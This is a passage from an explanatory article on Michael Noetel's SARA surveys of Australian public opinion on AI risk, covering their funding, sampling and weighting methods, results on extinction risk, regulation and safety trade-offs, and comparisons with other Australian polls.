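# Michael Noetel's surveys of Australian public opinion on AI risk

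## Who ran the surveys, and how they were made

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) is a survey of how much Australian adults worry about artificial intelligence, which harms they expect from it and what they want their government to do about it. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland (UQ), ran it with Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and other colleagues in early 2024 (SARA 2024, 1,141 people) and in 2025 (SARA 2025, 933 people). Noetel has since used the results to argue for stronger regulation and for an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises government on their risks.

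The first survey, SARA 2024, began collecting responses in January 2024, when Australian policy on AI was still undecided. More than 500 people and organisations had made submissions on a government discussion paper about "safe and responsible AI" in 2023, and the government published its interim response the same month the survey began. The government proposed to strengthen existing laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation, to develop a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labels for AI-made material, and to plan mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

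### The researchers

Before working on AI and opinion polling, Noetel did evidence synthesis in health, education and leadership, which he described as the start of his career in an earlier University of Queensland biography. Evidence synthesis means finding every study on a question, judging how good each one is and combining the results, often statistically in a meta-analysis. His publications from those years include a 2019 systematic review of mindfulness training for athletes, and he co-wrote trial plans for a school exercise programme and a mental health programme in boys' sports clubs. He also shared a grant to study children's screen time.

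He now works mainly on AI. The University of Queensland's current profile, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, lists four risks that guide his research: a sudden loss of control over advanced systems; gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another until they no longer control the outcome; the concentration of power in few hands; and misuse by rogue actors. Noetel has described his mission as "to reduce the worst risks from advanced AI" and to help people do the most good they can. He is therefore open about having a goal beyond measuring public opinion, which matters when interpreting the surveys.

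Saeri has a doctorate in social psychology from UQ and worked from 2018 at BehaviourWorks Australia, a research group at Monash University that advises governments and large organisations on behaviour. There he helped run a large, 18-month public survey on COVID-19 behaviour with the Victorian state government. When *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) presented the first results to a general audience, Noetel was a senior lecturer, Saeri a research project manager and Graham a research officer.

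All three also work with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies the technical and economic drivers of progress in computing. FutureTech houses the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which publishes free data and frameworks on AI risk, including a public catalogue of AI hazards called the AI Risk Repository. The initiative's *Team* page lists Saeri as project director, Graham as research officer and Noetel as research methods specialist. The three also helped write a study, reported by UQ News (2026), that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their views.

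UQ and Ready Research designed and conducted SARA 2024. Saeri, Noetel and Peter Slattery, who is now at MIT FutureTech, founded Ready Research in 2019 as a volunteer group doing behavioural science on topics of interest to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems. Ready Research has an academic arm at UQ, which Noetel leads, and a separate consulting team. Its stated aims are now to help people make important decisions, improve global health and reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

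### How the team made SARA 2024

Respondents filled in the questionnaire online, on Qualtrics, between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The questionnaire covered 14 possible harms from AI, priorities for government, support for particular policies and the chance of human extinction. The project took three people about two weeks of full-time work, which is quick and cheap for academic research.

The respondents came from a company called the Online Research Unit, which runs an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The theory of sampling error assumes a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. The panel doesn't meet that condition, because nobody knows the chance that a given Australian would have joined it.

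Researchers make up for this in two stages, one before the data come in and one after.

The first is quota sampling. The team set shares for gender, age group and state or territory, and recruited until the sample matched them. If the quota for men under 30 in Queensland is full, the next such man to volunteer is turned away. Quotas only control the traits they cover. Education wasn't one of them, so a sample could meet every quota and still contain far too many university graduates.

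The second stage was multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), using 2021 census figures on sex, age, state or territory, and education. It works in this order:

1. A statistical model estimates how people in each demographic group would answer, from their sex, age, location and education.
2. Where a group has few respondents, the model pulls its estimate towards what larger, similar groups suggest. This is the "multilevel" part.
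3. The researchers multiply each group's estimate by the number of such people in the census, add up the results and divide by the total population. This is the "poststratification".

The pulling in step 2 is necessary because there are so many groups. Two sexes, eight states and territories, and, assuming these numbers, six age bands and four levels of education make 384 combinations. If 1,141 people were spread evenly across them, each would have about three respondents. That is too few for a usable percentage, so the model has to use information from elsewhere in the sample.

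An invented example with only two groups shows what the census weighting does. Suppose the question is whether government should regulate AI.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Non-graduates | 50% | 70% | 84% |

The raw figure is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 84 = 77%. Using population shares instead of sample shares gives 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 84 = 79.8%. The correction is 2.8 points because graduates are over-represented by 20 points and their answers differ from other people's by 14 points (0.20 × 14 = 2.8). If the two groups had given the same answers, the surplus of graduates would have made no difference, so MRP matters most on questions that divide people by education, age or place.

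### How precise the figures are

Even a perfect random sample would miss the true figure slightly by chance. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is about ±2.3 percentage points for an 80% result from the 1,141 people in SARA 2024, and about ±3.2 points for a 50% result from the 933 people in SARA 2025.

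These margins of error are rough and probably too small, because the formula assumes a random sample and ignores the effect of weighting. Counting some respondents more than others makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, a loss statisticians call the "design effect". *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), which compared the views of voters and experts, had a design effect of 2.8 and widened its confidence intervals to match. If the same figure applied to SARA 2024, its 1,141 respondents would be as informative as a random sample of about 410, and the margin on an 80% result would grow from 2.3 points to 3.9. There is no reason to think SARA's loss was that large, since its quotas already kept the sample close to the population on three traits. The SARA 2024 team calculated confidence intervals from the MRP model, and for any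 particular result those are better than the textbook formula.

Comparing the two years needs even more caution, because each survey has its own error. For an answer near 80% in both years, a change of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. For an answer near 50%, that threshold rises to about 4.3 points.

Most of the headline results in both surveys are so lopsided that a shift of a few percentage points would not change their meaning. Two problems are larger than sampling error, and neither quotas nor MRP can fix them.

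First, panel members may differ from other Australians in ways nobody measured. MRP assumes that, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who did not. But a 45-year-old graduate in Perth who belongs to an online panel may spend more time online, have used more AI tools, or trust institutions less than a similar graduate who does not. To illustrate, if panel members in every group were five points more worried about AI than comparable people outside the panel, the adjusted result would be five points too high. Recruiting ten times as many panel members would narrow the margin of error without reducing this bias. The bias could equally run the other way, and the weighting cannot reveal it because the census does not record attitudes to technology.

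The second is the questions themselves. If a question's phrasing or answer options steer people towards an answer, they do so across education levels and ages, so reweighting those groups doesn't remove the bias. Soon after the first results came out, one of the researchers acknowledged not knowing whether people would have answered differently had the questions made the costs of each policy more prominent. The policy argument relies most on this part of the survey.

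### What is known about SARA 2025

Much less public information is available about the second survey. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives the number of respondents, 933, and some of the results. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) says the team compiled the technical report on 26 November 2025, so fieldwork presumably ended before then.

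Neither account gives:

- the dates of the fieldwork
- how the team recruited the respondents, and whether it used the same panel
- whether it set quotas, applied MRP or weighted the answers in some other way
- who paid.

This gap in the record gives little reason to doubt most single results, since the same team had published a detailed method a year earlier and may well have repeated it. It is a bigger problem for reading the surveys as a trend. If the second sample came from a different panel or was adjusted differently, a shift of several points between the years could come from the method rather than a change in opinion.

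### Money, affiliations and trust

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a grant-maker, paid for SARA 2024. Noetel chairs Effective Altruism Australia, a separate organisation in the same movement. According to his University of Queensland profile, it directs more than AU$7.5 million a year to cost-effective global programs. His position there does not mean he had any say over the fund's grants.

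The profile does not show who paid for SARA 2025. Its list of Noetel's grants includes an "AI Risk Initiative" donation for 2026 to 2028 and money from MIT for an index of how organisations respond to AI risk, but no grant for SARA 2024 or SARA 2025. SARA 2024 had an outside funder even though it is missing from the list, so the list can't be used to determine whether SARA 2025 had one too.

A movement that already regarded catastrophic AI risk as a priority paid for a survey on whether the public does too, and the researchers, who share that concern, wrote the questions. Noetel and colleagues then drew policy recommendations from their first results, including a dedicated regulator, independent audits and an "AI safety lab". The researchers' views could influence the surveys even if everyone acted in good faith. People who work on catastrophic risk may put more catastrophes on a list of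 harms than others would, or fail to notice that a question leaves out the benefits. The researchers also choose which findings to put first in the press release.

The team addressed some of the worry by disclosing the funder. An outside company supplied the respondents, and the quotas and census adjustment follow standard rules that leave little room for steering the results. The published method is detailed enough for critics to identify its weaknesses. UQ's research ethics office also reviewed and approved the project, but this is limited reassurance because ethics review mainly covers consent, privacy and harm to participants, and a survey can meet those standards and still contain leading questions.

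Open data would help more, because an outsider with the raw answers and the analysis code could rerun the model, try other weightings and look for results that the team left out of its summaries. After SARA 2024, the researchers said they would put both online soon. According to his profile, Noetel pre-registers his studies (records the analysis plan before seeing the data) and shares data and code. Neither statement establishes that the SARA files are public or that he pre-registered either survey.

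Releasing the full data set would let critics check every percentage, but it would not show how the same people would have answered a differently framed question. Finding that out would take another survey, preferably by researchers with other interests.

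## What Australians said about AI risk and regulation

SARA 2024 measured opinion in January and February 2024, and its results may understate how worried Australians are now. The share who told the Lowy Institute, a think tank, that AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 65% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

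### What worried people in 2024

Of the 14 possible harms in the questionnaire, respondents were most concerned about AI that acts in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy or out of line with human values. Their other main worries were job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and AI failures in critical infrastructure such as power or water. AI-assisted surveillance and biased decisions worried them least.

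The top item is broad enough that people could call AI "untrustworthy" because they had caught a chatbot inventing facts or because they feared that a very capable system would escape human control. Both groups would express high concern, so the result is good evidence that Australians wanted AI to be dependable, but weaker evidence that they had loss of control in mind.

Noetel and colleagues saw a gap between these worries and the risks that government and the media tend to focus on. The government's interim response had concentrated on privacy, online safety and disinformation, while respondents worried more about unsafe systems, cyber attacks and unemployment. The ranking of the 14 harms is only relative, though, so many respondents may still have been quite worried about low-ranked harms such as bias or surveillance.

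Australians were divided on AI. About four in ten supported developing it, about three in ten opposed it, and roughly three in ten had no clear view. About four in ten thought AI would do more good than harm, and about as many thought it would do more harm than good.

### Extinction and the 80% headline

The best-known result of SARA 2024 is that 80% of Australians want AI risk to be a global priority. In their newspaper article, Noetel and colleagues wrote of "preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", but elsewhere they tied the same result to the risk of human extinction. Extinction is a narrower idea, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe by almost any definition without being extinction.

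The extinction version is probably closer to what respondents read. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers and company heads signed it, and the extinction version follows it almost word for word. The researchers also presented their result as agreement with those experts and leaders, which suggests they showed the public the statement itself or something very like it. "Catastrophic risks" looks like a looser paraphrase for newspaper readers.

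People can reasonably agree with the statement without believing that extinction is likely, just as they insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Only about one in three Australians thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if all of them were among the 80% who agreed, about 47% of Australians supported the priority without thinking extinction moderately likely.

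AI came third among the possible causes of extinction that respondents compared, behind nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics and asteroid impacts. This ranking is probably more reliable than the one-in-three figure, because one respondent may use "moderately likely" for a 10% chance and another for 50%. Soon after the results came out, one of the researchers said that most people are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. Many expert estimates of extinction risk fall in or near that range, so the one-in-three figure should not be treated as a comparable forecast.

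### What people wanted the government to do in 2024

The team asked respondents to choose their top three AI priorities for the Australian government from a list. More people chose preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" than any other option. At least one in four chose each of these:

- requiring audits to make sure AI models are safe before release
- making AI companies liable for harm
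- preventing AI from causing human extinction
- reducing job losses from AI
- making sure people know when AI has produced the content they see.

Respondents had three picks each from a long list, so an option could come first even if well under half of them chose it. The most popular option was also broad, since "dangerous" outcomes could include a faulty medical device as well as a global disaster, and it overlapped with the separate option on extinction. Still, respondents could have chosen "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone", and fewer did.

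Support for a regulator was much more one-sided, at 86%, which Noetel and colleagues elsewhere rounded to nine in ten. They compared the proposed body to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the national regulator of medicines and medical devices. The comparison helps respondents picture what a regulator does, but it may also raise support, because it brings to mind an established agency and a product that most people agree needs checking before sale. It leaves out the difficult parts of the proposal, such as which AI systems would need approval and how long approval would take.

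Two-thirds of Australians supported a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up.

About 40% of Australians supported developing AI and about 67% supported a pause, so only about 7% need to have supported both. At least 26% must have supported both development and a national regulator (40 + 86 − 100), which is about two-thirds of everyone who supported development. One of the researchers tentatively suggested that people like technology but want government to protect them from its worst risks, and compared this with Australians' support for both nuclear-powered submarines and a ban on nuclear weapons.

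The researchers have given two figures for how many Australians want their country to lead internationally on AI. One is eight in ten, for leading the international development and governance of AI. The other, from the newspaper article, is nine in ten, for a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI development. These could come from separate questions, since a person may want Australia to lead on rules without expecting it to lead on building AI, or from one result near 85% that was rounded both ways. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, an advocacy document, gives a third figure, 94% for leading on governance, without a source. If that figure comes from SARA 2024, separate questions are the more likely explanation. The choice between eight and nine makes no difference to any policy argument, but "at least eight in ten" is the safest summary.

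### Trust and regulation in 2025

SARA 2025 asked less than earlier surveys about which harms people feared, and more about whom they trusted, how safe AI should be and what they would give up for safety.

According to Noetel, 94% of respondents expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. "Expect" here must mean something like "require" rather than "predict", since only 23% said they trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

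Noetel puts the aviation standard at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. Most people know that flying is very safe, and 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe, but few are likely to have had such a number in mind. The question also covers "AI systems" in general, although mistakes by a spelling checker and by a system that controls a power grid have very different consequences. The answers are strong evidence that respondents want AI to be very safe, but not that they had worked out a numerical limit. This matters because Noetel goes on to compare the aviation figure with expert estimates of catastrophic risk.

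Respondents also thought government was doing too little:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will government regulate AI too little or too much? | 74% worried more about too little, 26% about too much |
| Should government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% chose managing risks |
| Does regulation already lag behind the technology? | 83% believed it does |

The first of these was a forced choice between two options, with no middle answer. Some of the 74% may hardly have thought about the subject. Suppose 40% of respondents had no real opinion and split evenly between the answers. They would add 20 points to each side, leaving the people with a real opinion divided 54 to 6. The 74% would then overstate how many people were worried about weak regulation, but understate how one-sided opinion was among those who had one. If the undecided people instead tended to choose whichever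 answer sounded more careful, the forced choice would exaggerate both.

The question about risk and innovation presents the two as competing aims, but Noetel argues that stronger safeguards would lead more people to use AI. Someone who agrees might want government to do both, and their answer would show only which they put first.

### Why people avoid AI, and what would raise their trust

When the team asked what stops people from using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% said they did not trust the companies that make it. Noetel stresses that lack of knowledge was not the top barrier, and concludes that making AI trustworthy will increase adoption more than education campaigns about its benefits.

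If only 23% of respondents trust technology companies on safety, the other 77% either distrust them or are unsure. Only 32% named distrust as a barrier to using AI. Assuming the team put both questions to the whole sample, at least 45% of respondents (77 − 32) lacked confidence in the companies but did not name distrust as a barrier. Privacy is the better-supported explanation for low use, and rules about frontier AI safety would not necessarily address privacy concerns.

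About nine in ten respondents said that safeguards would increase their trust. The safeguards Noetel lists include mandatory safety testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), published the day the government announced the institute, reported that 90% said an AI safety institute would increase their trust.

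These high figures are unsurprising, because very few people would trust AI less once someone had started to check it. The realistic answers are "more" and "no difference", and a respondent whose trust would rise slightly counts the same as one who would start using AI at work the next day. The results show that hardly anyone regards safeguards as pointless. They can't show which safeguard would help most, because nearly everyone approved of all of them, and they don't measure what people would do once the institute existed.

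### Trading time and benefits for safety

Most of the questions above let respondents ask for more safety without giving anything up. SARA 2025 also included trade-offs, and these are the most informative part of the survey. Noetel reports three results:

- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years if this cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%.
- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
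- Half would not accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

Noetel does not say how many deaths count as "catastrophic" in these questions, so respondents may have pictured anything from a very large disaster to the end of humanity.

The question about a 10-year delay rests on three assumptions. The first is that the risk without a delay is exactly 5%, although the expert estimates Noetel cites range from 2% to 25%. The second is that waiting removes nine-tenths of that risk. The actual reduction would depend on what researchers and governments did during the ten years, and a decade without progress on safety might achieve very little. The third is that the delay happens everywhere. Australia could not bring that about alone, and if some developers carried on in secret, the world would have the drawbacks of a delay without the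 reduction in risk.

The 80% is the share of respondents who would accept a delay that is certain to work, but a real delay might not work. If a respondent thought it had only a one-in-four chance of working, the expected cut in risk would fall from 4.5 percentage points to about 1.1. Some people would still accept the delay, but the published results don't show how many. They do show that most Australians don't regard speed as more important than a large reduction in risk, which is useful because governments often assume that voters want the benefits of new technology quickly.

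Some respondents may not have seen the delay as a sacrifice. In SARA 2024, about four in ten people expected AI to do more harm than good. Anyone who still thought so in 2025 could accept a 10-year or 50-year delay to advanced AI without feeling they had lost anything. This may help explain why a majority supported a 50-year delay, even though a 40-year-old respondent would be 90 when it ended. But fewer people supported a 50-year delay than a 10-year one, so the length did matter to some.

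The third question includes an explicit and very large benefit. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and assume the worst case, in which the catastrophe kills everyone at once. A person who refuses the offer can expect 40 more years, while one who accepts has a 99% chance of 60 more years, an average of 59.4. The two options become equal only when the risk reaches one in three, because two-thirds of 60 is 40. By this rough measure, accepting a 1% risk is much better than refusing it, even before counting the end of climate change, but half of the respondents refused.

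They could have had several reasons. Some may have considered that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone not yet born, which the calculation ignores. Some people think nobody has the right to gamble with the lives of others, however good the odds. Others may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits, or may not have wanted another 20 years. And some may have reacted to the word "catastrophic" without weighing the 1%. The reasons matter for policy because people who object to the gamble itself would probably refuse a risk of 0.1% too, while people who doubted the benefits might change their minds if AI began to produce them.

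The other half of the sample either would accept a risk of 1% or more, or were unsure. This is the most evenly divided result in SARA 2025, and it comes from the question that offered the most attractive benefits. That fits the researchers' doubt about the first survey, that people might have answered differently if the downsides had been more visible. It doesn't prove it, because the questions differ in other ways. Approving a delay sounds cautious, whereas accepting a risk of catastrophe for a reward sounds reckless regardless of the size of either.

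### Whether opinion changed between the surveys

None of the main published results from SARA 2025 repeats a question from the main results of SARA 2024, so they do not show a trend. Some pairs of results look similar enough to mislead:

| Subject | SARA 2024 | SARA 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI down | Two-thirds supported a six-month pause so that regulators could catch up | 80% supported a 10-year delay that cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% |
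| Regulation | 86% wanted a new national regulator | 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much |
| Priorities | Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes was the most common choice from a list | 72% put managing risks ahead of driving innovation |

The 13-point rise in support for slowing AI in the first row doesn't show that opinion changed, because the questions differed. The 2024 question said only that slowing AI would give regulators time, while the 2025 question said it would reduce risk tenfold. The larger benefit would attract more support even if nobody had changed their mind. The 12-point fall in support for regulation in the second row doesn't show a change either, because a person can want a regulator and still worry that it will go too far.

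Privacy is another example. In 2024, AI-assisted surveillance was among the harms that concerned people least, but in 2025 privacy was the most common reason for not using AI. Australians may have become more protective of their data, but the results are equally consistent with no change. Surveillance is something governments and companies do to people, and in 2024 it was being compared with cyber attacks and autonomous weapons. Someone deciding whether to paste a medical letter into a chatbot is thinking about their own data, not comparing privacy with other harms.

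## How the results compare with other Australian polls

Other polls have asked Australians about the same subjects in different words, so they give a rough idea of which SARA results depend on the survey's phrasing and answer options (a "wording effect"). None of these polls involved Noetel's team, but some of their sponsors campaign for stronger regulation.

### Extinction

About one in three people in SARA 2024 thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Roy Morgan, a market research company, got lower figures in text-message polls that asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", yes or no. Its *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023) reports that 20% of 1,481 people aged 16 and over said yes on 9–11 August 2023. Roy Morgan ran that poll with the Campaign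 for AI Safety, an association that wants the government to ban dangerous AI. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), also from Roy Morgan, reports that 25% of 3,543 adults said yes on 2–4 October 2025. The rise is about twice what chance would explain in random samples of those sizes.

The same person could answer the two surveys differently without changing their mind. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% over 20 years and thinks every year is equally dangerous. Their estimate over 50 years would then be 23% (1 − 0.9^2.5), so they might answer "no" to Roy Morgan and "moderately likely" to SARA.

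The wording and answer options matter too. Read literally, "presents a risk" includes even a one-in-a-thousand chance, so Roy Morgan's question should have drawn more agreement than SARA's. Three-quarters still said no in 2025, probably because most people took "a risk" to mean a serious one. A scale with several steps also lets doubtful people choose an answer short of a plain yes.

A third wording produced a much higher figure. The polling company Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,004 adults online on 7–11 August 2025 for the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation. Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) reports that 59% agreed that AI is "an existential threat to humankind", with 27% of them choosing the top answer on the scale. Roy Morgan found 25% two months later, and opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in between. The Minderoo statement had no time limit,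 some people may understand an "existential threat" as something milder than extinction, and respondents tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them. SARA's one in three is well within this range. It is good evidence that a sizeable minority takes extinction seriously, but the exact share depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### Risks and benefits

The Lowy Institute asks people to weigh AI's potential benefits against its potential risks to society, and offers two answers. The share choosing "risks" rose from 52% in 2024 to 65% in November 2026. Over the same period, the share choosing "benefits" fell from 45% to 34%, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Nearly all of the rise in "risks" had come by March 2026, when Xinhua reported the figure as 64%.

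Roy Morgan found a similar rise on a different question. The share who thought AI creates more problems than it solves rose from 57% in 2023 to 65% in 2025. Half the sample saw the reverse statement, that AI solves more problems than it creates, so people's tendency to agree with statements should roughly cancel out.

The Minderoo Foundation's Safe AI Campaign included "unsure" as a third answer in its poll, which Talbot Mills conducted online with 2,010 adults on 20–28 January 2026. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) reports that 46% said the risks outweigh the benefits, 33% said the benefits outweigh the risks and 21% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure, 58% chose risks, so the extra option accounts for about two-thirds of the 18-point gap with Lowy's 64%. The share choosing risks was also 46% in August 2025, so this series shows no recent rise.

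*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that only 30% of Australians believed the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. This is close to Lowy's 34% and the campaign's 33%. The optimistic share changes little with the wording of the question, but the pessimistic share ranges from 46% to 65%, which suggests that undecided people mostly choose "risks" when they have to choose.

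SARA 2024 found Australians evenly split on whether AI would be a net good or a net harm. Lowy's 2024 result was also nearly even, so SARA's result was probably accurate at the time, but it no longer describes Australian opinion well.

The other polls also suggest how online panels might be biased. In the campaign's January survey, 52% of people who used AI tools thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 80% of those who didn't. If panel members use AI more than other Australians, panels will understate concern. A panel with ten percentage points too many AI users would give a figure about three points too low on that question.

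### Which harms people put first

Preventing catastrophe came first among the government priorities in SARA 2024, but the Safe AI Campaign names jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the top concerns in its own survey. Its respondents had first described the biggest risk of AI in their own words, with no list to choose from:

| Biggest risk, in people's own words | January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Job losses | 22% |
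| Misinformation and deepfakes | 15% |
| Privacy breaches and surveillance | 15% |
| Crime and cyber misuse | 11% |
| Loss of control over AI | 10% |

Part of the difference comes from the answer options, because SARA's most-chosen option was so broad. If the campaign's coders had combined crime and loss of control into one category, it would have reached 21%, almost as high as jobs.

The two surveys also asked different questions, and the risk people consider biggest is not necessarily the one they most want government to deal with. In its August 2025 survey, the Minderoo Foundation asked the 584 people who had chosen strict rules for their main reason. Preventing harm came first, at 31%, and loss of control second, at 18%. Only 8% named jobs and services, although job losses were the most common answer when the full sample was asked about AI's biggest risk. These 584 people were the keenest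 supporters of regulation, so their answers can't be taken to represent everyone, but they fit SARA's finding that people look to government for safety in particular.

SARA's ranking of individual harms is less reliable. It put unsafe and untrustworthy AI first, but when the Safe AI Campaign asked people about 17 possible concerns, AI "becoming conscious" and escaping human control came 16th. Surveillance was near the bottom in SARA 2024, but loss of privacy through tools such as facial recognition came sixth in the campaign's poll. The mention of consciousness may have made loss of control sound like science fiction, and facial recognition is easier to picture than "AI-assisted surveillance". Between 66% and 84% of people were concerned about each item, so a small wording effect could move an item several places.

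SARA's findings on misuse are more consistent with other polls. The Australian National University's National Security College asked more than 12,000 people, in November 2024 and July 2025, to rate 15 threats to the country over the next decade. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) reported that the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses ranked first in July, with 77% calling it a major or moderate threat. A severe economic crisis was second at 75%, and climate change was sixth at 67%. This supports SARA's finding that people worry about cyber attacks, but it provides little evidence about concern over accidents or loss of control, because the question was about deliberate attacks.

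People rarely raise AI unless someone asks about it. In the August 2025 Minderoo survey, only one of 2,004 respondents mentioned AI when asked to name the key issue facing Australia in one word. In SARA 2024, 80% agreed with a statement that called AI risk a global priority, but probably few of them would have named AI unprompted.

Other Australian surveys have had more respondents than SARA, although Noetel's University of Queensland profile describes it as "the largest study of how Australians perceive AI". SARA 2024 and SARA 2025 had 2,074 respondents between them, about a third of the National Security College's July sample alone. The college was studying national security, so its survey might not count as a study of AI. But an Australian National University survey of April 2023 also covered attitudes to AI, with almost 4,500 adults, according to ANU Reporter's *Australians sceptical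 when it comes to future of AI*. SARA could be the largest only in some other sense, such as how thoroughly it covers catastrophic risk.

### Regulation with and without a middle option

The Safe AI Campaign's survey is the best test of SARA 2025's forced choices, because it asked about regulation both with and without a middle option. Respondents first chose between strict rules "even if it slows innovation", minimal rules, and a "balanced approach" with clear rules that still allow innovation. Fifty-three per cent chose the balanced approach. The survey then asked those people which way they leaned, "even if only slightly", and combined their answers with everyone else's.

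| Survey | Choice offered | More caution | Less caution | Balanced | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 | Strict, balanced or minimal rules | 36% | 5% | 53% | 5% |
| Safe AI Campaign, with leaners added | Strict or minimal rules | 69% | 22% | – | 9% |
| Minderoo Foundation, August 2025 | Heavy regulation, or government stifles the benefits | 59% | 31% | – | 10% |
| SARA 2025 | Manage risks or drive innovation | 72% | – | – | – |
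| SARA 2025 | Worry about too little or too much regulation | 74% | 26% | – | – |

Almost half of the campaign's 69% had preferred balance and only leaned towards strict rules. Excluding unsure respondents, the figure would be 76%, close to SARA's two results. SARA's forced choices therefore measured the direction of opinion well, but they don't show how many people would rather not choose. About seven in ten Australians appear to lean towards caution, but it would be misleading to say that they all want strict rules.

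The 53% who chose the balanced option were still choosing regulation, because it promised "clear rules to protect people". Together with those who chose strict rules, they made up nearly nine in ten respondents. The balanced option was also the easiest to like, since it promised both protection and innovation without a trade-off. When the Minderoo Foundation tried the same three options in focus groups in mid-2025, most participants preferred balance but had little idea what it would look like in practice.

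Support for some kind of regulation is high however pollsters word the question. Gillespie and colleagues found that 77% of Australians think regulation is necessary, and only 30% consider current laws and safeguards adequate. In the August 2025 Minderoo survey, 79% supported an independent oversight body and 87% wanted companies to test AI for safety before release. In SARA 2024, 86% supported a national regulator. This is similar to the other polls' levels of support, so if the comparison with the medicines regulator raised support, the effect was probably modest.

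However, questions that ask for support or agreement tend to make every proposal look more popular. In the same Minderoo survey, 45% agreed with letting innovation fix problems as they arise, but only 4% chose minimal rules (letting the market decide and regulating "only if issues arise") when respondents could also choose stricter options.

Trust in AI companies is also consistently low across polls. It was 23% in SARA 2025. The Safe AI Campaign found that 28% thought these companies were probably working hard on guardrails, while 62% thought they were more likely to be pursuing profit at any cost.

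About nine in ten SARA respondents said they would trust AI more with safeguards, but the Minderoo survey suggests that the increase may be modest for many people. Its respondents could say how much an independent watchdog would increase trust. While 83% expected at least a small increase, only 34% said "a lot more".

### Whether SARA inflated people's concern

When Saeri posted the first results on a forum for effective altruists in March 2024, a reader worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt, because their answers seemed surprisingly close to the views of specialists in existential risk. Noetel replied that he was not surprised, because members of the public had put the risk from AI at about 5% in an earlier forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. He also wondered whether clearer trade-offs would have changed the answers, and asked for suggestions.

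The tournament is a weak defence, because a survey that asks people to estimate the probability of extinction could inflate concern in the same way. The reader replied that SARA's results seemed to imply a risk above 5% anyway.

Some evidence suggests that people become more cautious about AI while answering a survey about it. The August 2025 Minderoo survey included its question about strict, balanced and minimal rules twice. Support for strict rules rose from 28% to 35% the second time, when the question began with "After hearing more information". Views in the focus groups also became more negative as people talked. Respondents may have picked up the survey's tone, or they may have been thinking properly about the subject for the first time. A seven-point shift would matter for a close result, but it would still leave support for a regulator at around 80%.

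SARA 2025's trade-off questions only partly answer the objection. Respondents had to give something up for safety, but they were also told how large the risk was. Someone who privately thought AI harmless could still accept a 10-year delay because the question set the risk at 5%. The answers show how much weight people give to a risk once they accept that it exists, but the objection was about how worried they were in the first place. The trade-offs Noetel reports also include no downside to a regulator, audits or an AI safety institute, the policies he recommends.

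The Safe AI Campaign did mention slower innovation as a drawback of strict rules, and 69% of respondents still chose or leaned towards them. So the general preference for caution doesn't depend on leaving out the drawbacks. SARA 2024's finding that preventing catastrophe is the top priority for government has no comparable support and rests on a single list of options. A fairer test would split the sample at random, as Roy Morgan did with its statements, and tell only half the respondents about each policy's drawbacks.

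## Noetel's case for an AI safety institute and stronger regulation

In 2024 Noetel's main argument for stronger regulation was that the public wanted it. By 2026 he was also arguing that regulation would help the economy, because people would use AI more if they trusted it.

### How the argument developed

In their March 2024 article, Noetel and colleagues contrasted the survey results with the government's interim response, which they described as targeted and voluntary. They said Australians wanted safety and regulation to come first. Their proposals included:

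- an AI safety lab with the technical skill to audit or monitor the most advanced systems
- a dedicated AI regulator
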